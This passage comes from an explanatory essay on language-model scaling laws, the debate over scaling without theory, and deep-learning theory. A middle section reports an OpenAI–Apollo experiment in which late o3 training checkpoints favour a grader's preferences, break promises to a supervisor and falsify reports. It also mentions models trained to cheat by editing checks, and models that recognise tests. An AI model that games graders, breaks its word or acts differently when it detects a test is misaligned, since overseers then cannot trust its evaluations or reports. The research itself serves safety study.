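B/D^b is the extra loss from training the network on only part of the language and for a limited number of updates.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, since a larger model and more data can shrink them towards zero. The formula's structure has some theory behind it, because statisticians have long divided prediction error in this way, but no theory gave the values of its five constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues had to find by fitting.

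Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the constants from 240 of the runs and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

### Deriving the best split

Given the formula, finding the best split takes only a little calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so a lab with a fixed budget that chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D gives the loss as a function of N alone:

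L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third rises because a larger model sees less text. The minimum is where the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N and multiplying through by N gives

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by exactly as much as giving it 1% more data. Anywhere else, the lab could do better by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

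N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). With the refitted constants, G is about 0.12, and the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49.

If a and b were equal, the number of tokens per parameter would stay the same as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this case, in which the ratio depends only on A, B and the shared exponent. If the exponent is 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the ratio is the well-known 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted exponents differ slightly, so the best ratio falls from about 18 at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to 16 at 10^26 FLOP. This decline is too small to be meaningful, given the standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent.

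Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the refitted formula recommends about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. They trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the refitted formula, Chinchilla's gain over Gopher came from training on more data.

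| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total, in nats | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla lost a little from its smaller size but gained more from its additional data. The predicted difference between it and Gopher was only 0.026 nats, but the difference in ability was considerable. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four of them.

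The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and data mixture and a better optimiser, the procedure that turns each error signal into an update. Because it was trained on four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some test material. And Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at this scale. But the result was large and in the direction they had predicted.

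### What ten times the compute does

The derivation also shows how fast the reducible loss falls when a lab always chooses the best split. Both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the refitted exponents this is C^(−0.178), which Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give as the Chinchilla result. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.178) of the reducible loss, or 66%, so it removes about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. (Rounding the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 first gives 47.)

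Scaling could remove at most 0.157 nats of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, because the rest is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92, a drop of less than 3%, whereas Kaplan's law predicts a drop of 11%. Pearce and Song attribute part of the difference to Kaplan's formula lacking E, the constant that represents irreducible loss. Without it, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows.

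At 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and a run that halved the remaining reducible loss would cost almost $7 billion. Even with compute growing fivefold each year, labs would need about two and a half years to halve it by scaling alone. Anyone who thinks the expense worthwhile must believe that small reductions in loss bring large gains in ability. Kaplan and colleagues suggested this in 2020, when they wrote that the loss's distance from its floor might be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. The gap between Chinchilla and Gopher on exam questions is consistent with that, though it is only one comparison.

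Compute-optimal training minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses this limit of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses about as much training compute as one with 490 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, which is roughly what the fitted formula recommends for that budget. The smaller model's predicted loss is only 0.004 nats higher, and it uses 59% less compute per generated token. A lab with many users will usually accept that trade, even though a compute-optimal run could have reached the same loss with about a quarter less training compute. The formula was fitted to models that use all their parameters on every token, so these figures are only approximate for a mixture-of-experts model.

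### Forecasting GPT-4

A formula that fits past training runs may still fail on the next one. OpenAI tested whether such a formula would hold for its largest model at the time and reported the results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's full compute without using any results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

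OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. Small models solve hard problems so rarely that a count of solved problems shows no progress until the models are much larger, but a rise in the pass rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is easy to see on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI therefore averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over many problems and found that this average fell as a power law in training compute. It could extend the curve to GPT-4 using only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

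OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was accurate. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The forecasts of GPT-4's performance are the strongest single piece of evidence for scaling without theory, because OpenAI fixed the numbers in advance and extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 or 10,000 in compute. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. They also don't know how many forecasts went unreported. "GPT-4 Technical Report" acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict, and a smooth curve for one measure of coding does not show that other abilities have one.

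### Reinforcement learning

These laws all concern pretraining, but labs now also train models in later stages, such as RL. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's loss figures that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from those later stages. If RL were unpredictable, the case for scaling would cover only part of how labs now make a model.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar law for RL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems with checkable answers. As the model trained, they measured its pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind. Loss has no natural upper limit, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and it often levels off well below that. They therefore used an S-shaped curve:

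R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling that training approaches. M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If s is 1, the model has made 90% of its gain at nine times M, and further training adds very little.

The researchers varied one part of the training setup at a time, such as the training objective, the numerical precision, or the way they grouped and selected problems. They fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. They then combined the best choices into a recipe, ScaleRL, and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

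Most of the choices affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling itself. A few did raise or lower it. For example, using higher-precision numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. This engineering detail mattered more than many changes that sound more important. A lab therefore cannot just pick any RL method and add compute, because a poor recipe can look better early on and still level off lower.

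The study is weaker evidence for the scaling position than the GPT-4 forecast. It extended its curves by a factor of about two or three, while OpenAI extended its curves by a factor of thousands, and it measured success on problems much like those in training. The study's 400,000 GPU-hours in total are less than 1% of the 69 million chip-hours in a 10^26 FLOP run. Nobody has published a comparable test of RL at that scale.

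Microsoft AI (2026) has since reported on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model whose RL it designed for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. On a log-linear climb, each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. The company plots such climbs on competition mathematics, programming problems and repairs to real software. These climbs are consistent with the S-shaped curve, whose middle stretch is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. A score with a maximum must level off eventually, but we cannot tell when from a straight stretch alone.

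### Two years of bad advice

The history of scaling laws raises an obvious objection. From 2020 to 2022, labs followed Kaplan's scaling law, which was wrong, and built some of the largest models in the world with the wrong ratio of parameters to training data. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. If fitted curves can mislead a whole field, a lab that relies on them is taking a large risk.

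The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute was wasted. For each model below, the last column shows the share of its compute that a run with the best split would have needed to reach the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
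| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 34% |

The models were trained on different data with different tokenizers, so the percentages are approximate. The formula also fits badly for runs with fewer than about 0.4 tokens per parameter, which is close to the ratio for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Even so, developers clearly kept making models larger while training them on about the same amount of text, and each step wasted a larger share of the compute.

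Hoffmann and colleagues found the error by running more and larger experiments, but their explanation of it was mostly wrong. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update in training, follows a schedule: it usually rises during a warmup period and then decays. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse than they were, because the learning rate had not had time to decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gave a related explanation in October 2026, saying that Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early part of training.

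Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They did more than 900 runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows.

| Step | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproducing Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
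| Matching the decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings, without decay | 0.50 |

The published exponent of 0.73 is lower than the starting figure here because Kaplan's team had noticed a problem with batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, and later partly corrected for it. Learning-rate decay, the supposed cause of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents, made little difference. After fixing the other errors, Porian and colleagues got Hoffmann's exponent without any decay.

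The real errors were all worst for small models. Kaplan's team did not count the compute in the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest models in Porian's set and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total, so those models needed extra data to get past it. The batches were so large that small models received only a few hundred updates.

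These errors shrank as models grew, which changed the line's slope, and the change was mistaken for part of the scaling law. An error of the same size at every scale would only have moved the line up or down. Using an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes little difference within the range of the experiments, but extrapolating it over a thousandfold increase in compute gives a model almost five times too large.

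Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula using Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out the embeddings that represent the vocabulary, and simulated runs at Kaplan's smaller sizes. The simulations gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models, of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count. They attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters are counted, while Porian and colleagues also give substantial weight to warmup and tuning. Embeddings make up an unusually large share of the parameters in models as small as Pearce and Song's, so Porian's broader account is probably closer to the truth for the models Kaplan's team trained.

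Hoffmann's paper had an error too. Its formula, with the original constants, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the paper's other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the mismatch and reconstructed the data from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They also found that the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The error occurred because the fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. It did little harm because Chinchilla followed the other two methods.

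Better experiments exposed the mistake of 2020, and further experiments and careful accounting explained it. Pearce and Song's algebra helped, but it started from a fitted formula and worked out how a different way of counting would change it. Nobody corrected the exponent by deriving it from how networks learn. This evidence supports the claim that experiments can correct a fitted law, though the correction took two years and a correct explanation took two more.

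A derivation could still have saved those years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. A lab that knew the mechanism would have had a reason to expect model size and data to grow together. It could also have recognised that the effect of a long warmup on small models was not due to scaling.

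The price of such a mistake has risen as well. At the 2024 rental price, Gopher's training would cost about 700,000 dollars, although it cost more on the chips of its day. Wasting half of that run would lose about 350,000 dollars, while wasting half of a run the size of Grok 4's would lose about 350 million. Kaplan and colleagues published curves that did much to persuade labs that they could proceed without a theory, but they ended their paper hoping for one. They compared their laws to thermodynamics and wanted a theory that would explain them as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

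## The case that scaling without understanding is unsafe

Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a theory but went ahead without one. Machine-learning researchers had already argued publicly about working this way in December 2017, before the first GPT model. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won the Test of Time award for an earlier paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. According to Synced (2017), Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, with researchers collecting tricks that worked well in practice without knowing why.

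Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also called Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because a similar preference for provable methods had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked.

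In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult and wanted better experiments more than theorems. They complained that practitioners adjust their networks until the usual training procedure can fit them. As a result, an optimiser that reduces training error faster can produce a model that does worse on new data.

LeCun's history is broadly right, but it doesn't count against Rahimi and Recht's request for simple experiments. Although the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with little theory of lift, they had spent the last months of 1901 on such experiments, measuring model wings in a wind tunnel they built themselves.

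The quarrel was about how to do good research, and the danger LeCun spoke of was danger to the field. Cryptography is a better precedent for the safety question. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. A cipher can seem to work perfectly while an enemy reads every message, so a record of success does not show that it is secure. Critics of scaling similarly worry that an AI model could do well on every test and still be unsafe.

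### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme version of the safety argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", as quoted in Lawfare. Their chapter on alignment (making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend) is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*.

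Labs grow these systems rather than craft them, in the book's phrase. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the book's online supplements, distinguishes the training code, which engineers know well, from the numbers the code produces, which almost nobody looks at. Because they understand the code, some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands AI.

In the supplement *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. For comparison, they describe one of the best feats of interpretability they had seen by the end of 2024. Language models of the time tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent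 laboratory, examined which internal values were most active in a small Meta model as it answered. Some of the strongest were linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and among dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the big problems require. The range isn't based on a calculation, and its width shows how little anyone knows about how far interpretability has to go.

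Few experts dispute that frontier AI systems are poorly understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. LeCun and the programmer John Carmack also signed the statement. Interpretability researchers rejected the claim at once, and Carmack later conceded that it was clearly incorrect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the same diagnosis as Yudkowsky and Soares. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) compares training to growing a plant. The developer chooses the architecture and the data, as a gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but does not decide the resulting structure. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), where he says a gardener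 can raise a tomato plant without any idea of how it works.

Amodei traces many of AI's risks to this opacity. Developers who cannot see the mechanism behind a model's behaviour cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They can find jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. Conversation is a poor test for deceit, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Opacity also makes the danger hard to prove, which in Amodei's view helps explain why some people find the arguments about power-seeking AI compelling and others find them laughable. Being unable to see inside a model is a reason to be uncertain about its aims, but it is not evidence that they are bad.

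Interpretability had made progress by the time Amodei wrote. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin, and they could follow each step. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

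Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, these systems will arrive three to nine years before there is a reliable way to inspect them. He proposed more research, more disclosure by companies, and export controls on chips, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. That lead would not close the gap unless the research also sped up.

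The two camps differ most over what to do. Amodei thinks the technology's progress can't be stopped and wants to steer it, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that interpretability would be enough, because reading what a model is computing does not by itself let anyone change it as they want.

Both camps want to know what a particular model computes and why, so a better scaling law would not satisfy either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to understanding a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be true but useless to someone who wants to know what the gears do. Similarly, someone could know every equation used in training and still be surprised by what the trained model does.

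### From a good score to a wrong guess

Lack of understanding is a safety problem only under further assumptions about training and testing. Suppose a lab trains a coding model with RL, rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. The checks evaluate the code but not the model's reasons for writing it, so training strengthens whatever internal process produced the passing code.

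A trained model might have learned, for example, to write what the user needs, to get past automatic checks, or to do whatever it expects the grader to approve. As long as the checks are accurate, all of these earn the same reward. In an earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Another group trained a program to diagnose pneumonia, and it learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

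More varied training can correct simple mistakes like these. If the designers had moved the coin around, running to the right would have stopped earning reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this remedy may not work on a model that seeks the grader's approval. If such a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it will score well on the new tasks too.

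The number of possible aims does not show how likely each one is. Training may favour the intended aim, perhaps because that aim is simpler or because the model has learned so much about human purposes from text. Logic alone does not show that bad aims are a practical problem, so supporters of the argument need evidence about which aims training produces.

A developer might hope to find out by testing, but tests cover only some situations. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate p could still be high enough that a clean record had a 5% chance:

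(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times daily. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves well only when it predicts that its output will be checked, no number of successful tests will show how it behaves otherwise.

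The danger of not understanding a model depends on what the model can do. If developers guess wrong about a chatbot's aims, the result might be an embarrassing answer, but the same mistake with a system that runs a company's servers could ruin the company. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high.

Most of this reasoning holds at any scale. The coin-collecting agent and the pneumonia program got good scores for the wrong reasons, though both were far smaller than today's language models. The limits of sampling would also apply to a model of any size.

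More compute makes models more capable, which increases the harm a wrong guess can do. Better methods also make models more capable, as Anthropic's 2026 models show, so this danger could grow even if training compute did not. More compute also makes it easier for a model to aim at the grader's approval. The coin-collecting agent could not have done this because it had no representation of a grader. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about how labs train and score models, and longer RL gives it more chances to earn reward by using that information. Højmark and colleagues expect that models that better understand their own situation will find this strategy more easily, even if labs do not increase RL compute.

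### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

The same researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to measure whether longer RL has this effect. They used four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of a single RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released.

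They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they had to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changed too. They did so by training the model further on invented memos, news articles and textbooks that described what the grader prefers, because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognise that it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

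Early attempts failed because a model following one party's wishes could behave the same way as a model following another's. The researchers had trained one practice model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents described a European law that favoured a certain coding style, the model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style.

The solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of each checkpoint. In copy A's documents, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In copy B's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

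gap = rate in copy A − rate in copy B

If copy A used them 70% of the time and copy B 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover six pairings, three matters of coding style and two directions, for a total of 144. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three parties. In pairings without the grader, the gap between the parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but smaller and inconsistent on two of the four main sets of tasks, one of which contained more realistic programming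 exercises.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands. The percentages below are the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

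| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach an honest model to lie. The other set of documents had the large effect, making the model keep its word nearly every time. That is still disturbing, because a developer who saw only the 9% rate of broken promises might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

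To check the method, the team applied it to models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the checks. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It rose from 2 to 15 points for one based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly. The method did worse on a model trained to please users, which still showed a slight gap in the grader's favour on three of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. All four checkpoints saw the same documents, so a bias in the wording could not by itself explain the rise.

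The study's largest weakness is that all its evidence about the growth of reward-seeking comes from one run of one model. The apparent growth might also arise because later checkpoints absorb documents better or have more room to recall them while reasoning, but the researchers examined these explanations and found none sufficient. They also tried a cruder measure, placing information about a grader directly in the tasks, and found almost no trend. The early and late checkpoints acted on that information in 39 to 42% of cases. The researchers trust this measure less because models can recognise such a set-up as a test.

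The experiment varied the length of RL, not the size of the model or the amount of pretraining, so it supports only part of the case against scaling, though it supports that part well. It shows that training on scores did not determine whose wishes the model would follow, and that in this run more training shifted the model towards following the grader's. It did not test whether safety training would have reversed this shift. The researchers suspect that such training might teach a reward-seeking model what graders want without changing its aims.

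### What older engineering could afford

The best reply to the safety argument extends LeCun's point from usefulness to safety. Doctors gave patients aspirin for seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they learned its proper doses and side effects from experience. Airliners became safe largely because investigators studied crashes. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air in 1954, engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and what they learned made later airliners safer. On this view, AI developers can also make their systems safe by watching for failures and correcting them, without waiting for a full theory.

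The analogy holds as long as people survive a failure and can correct its cause. Most failures of present AI systems meet this condition. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that a superintelligence's failure would not, because the superintelligence could prevent anyone from trying again. He compares a superintelligence to a space probe. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

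Yudkowsky's examples also show that understanding does not guarantee success. NASA knew the relevant physics when it built the Mars Observer, a probe it lost in 1993, probably because leaking fuel vapour exploded. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it would not explode. Yudkowsky thinks theory brought such projects close to success, and that AI companies lack even a theory.

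Others expect to learn a lot before any failure becomes irreversible. A LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach developers a great deal about alignment, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Yudkowsky does not deny this. The disagreement, as several participants recognised, is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones, and nobody has measured that.

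The o3 experiment provides some support for both sides. A tester who had examined only the early checkpoint would have seen a 16-point gap and badly underestimated the 78-point gap that came later in the same run. But the researchers did find the problem by experiment, without a theory of RL, and in a model too weak to stop them from studying it.

Aircraft and AI models also differ in how they respond to inspection. A wing does not become stronger because an engineer is watching, so a test in the water tank is informative about flight. Patients are harder to test, since many feel better because they expect a treatment to work. Medical researchers deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill and not telling patients or doctors who has received which. They did not need a theory of expectation to do this. Researchers can therefore still test a subject that reacts to being tested, provided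 that they can keep it from knowing what they are testing.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to implant a belief about the grader's preferences, and kept those preferences out of the task so that models would be less likely to recognise the test. When they instead stated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences openly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one case identified the task as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and the researchers are unsure that their method will work on future models, which might detect the implanted belief and suppress the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

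## The case that a theory of deep learning is within reach

A finished model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, but its developer can record everything that happened in training. Simon and colleagues base their case for a theory of deep learning on this ability to observe training. Anyone who trains a network has already written the equations that govern its training into the code, whereas astronomers had to infer the planets' equations of motion from observations.

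Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, which physicists have overcome before. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet physicists can relate its pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation because they do not track each molecule. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to work similarly, accurately predicting averages such as the loss but not individual parameters. They list ten open problems for the theory, including how to predict scaling-law exponents, and expect solutions within a decade.

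### Evidence from simpler systems

They support this forecast with research on five subjects: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely large, laws found through experiments, theories of training settings, and behaviour that very different systems share.

The exactly solvable networks include linear ones, whose layers only multiply and add. The smallest interesting example has two weights, a and b, in a chain. It multiplies its input by u = ab and has to learn the correct multiplier, s. If both weights start small and equal, and training takes tiny steps downhill on the squared error, then

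du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here t is training time. The multiplier u grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the target s. Starting from u = 0.001, it takes about 1.0 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitable data and starting weights, the training of a large linear network can be described by many independent equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data. The network therefore learns the patterns in order of strength, starting with the strongest. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

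Theorists have also found two kinds of behaviour as a network's width, the number of values in each layer, goes to infinity. In a "lazy" network each weight barely moves, but so many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. In a "rich" network the weights move much further, and the network develops internal features that suit the task. Finite networks show both behaviours. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three neurons.

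A good example of an experimental law concerns how sharply the loss curves around the network's current parameters. Suppose the loss is a simple valley with curvature h, and the network is a distance x from the bottom. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η takes it to

(1 − ηh)x

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that during successful training the largest curvature rises to about this limit and stays there, though theorists might have expected it to stay well below. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 it climbs to about 200. Others later derived the reason. When the network starts to oscillate across the valley, the oscillation pushes it back towards lower curvature.

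Experimenters found a regularity and theorists then explained it, as happened with Kepler's ellipses. The explanation is still incomplete, since nobody can say in general why the curvature rises to begin with. The cleanest results are also for training that uses the entire dataset at every step, which no lab does with a language model.

When different systems behave alike, it suggests that a theory can leave out the details in which they differ. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. When researchers gave the same noise to diffusion models with quite different architectures, the models produced nearly identical pictures. Some researchers believe that large models also converge on similar internal representations, but the evidence for this is weaker because the apparent similarity depends on how they measure it.

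### Choosing a learning rate by theory

Research on training settings has had the clearest practical use. Before a run, a lab must choose the learning rate and other hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so a value that works for a small model can ruin the training of a large one.

Suppose a neuron multiplies n incoming values, each near 1 or −1, by n weights and adds up the results. The weights start with random signs, so most of the contributions cancel. If the weights have a typical starting size of 1/√n, the sum is about 1 in size whatever n is. Backpropagation updates move each weight in whichever direction pushes the sum the required way, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so the change in the sum is proportional to n.

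| | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight | 0.1 | 0.01 |
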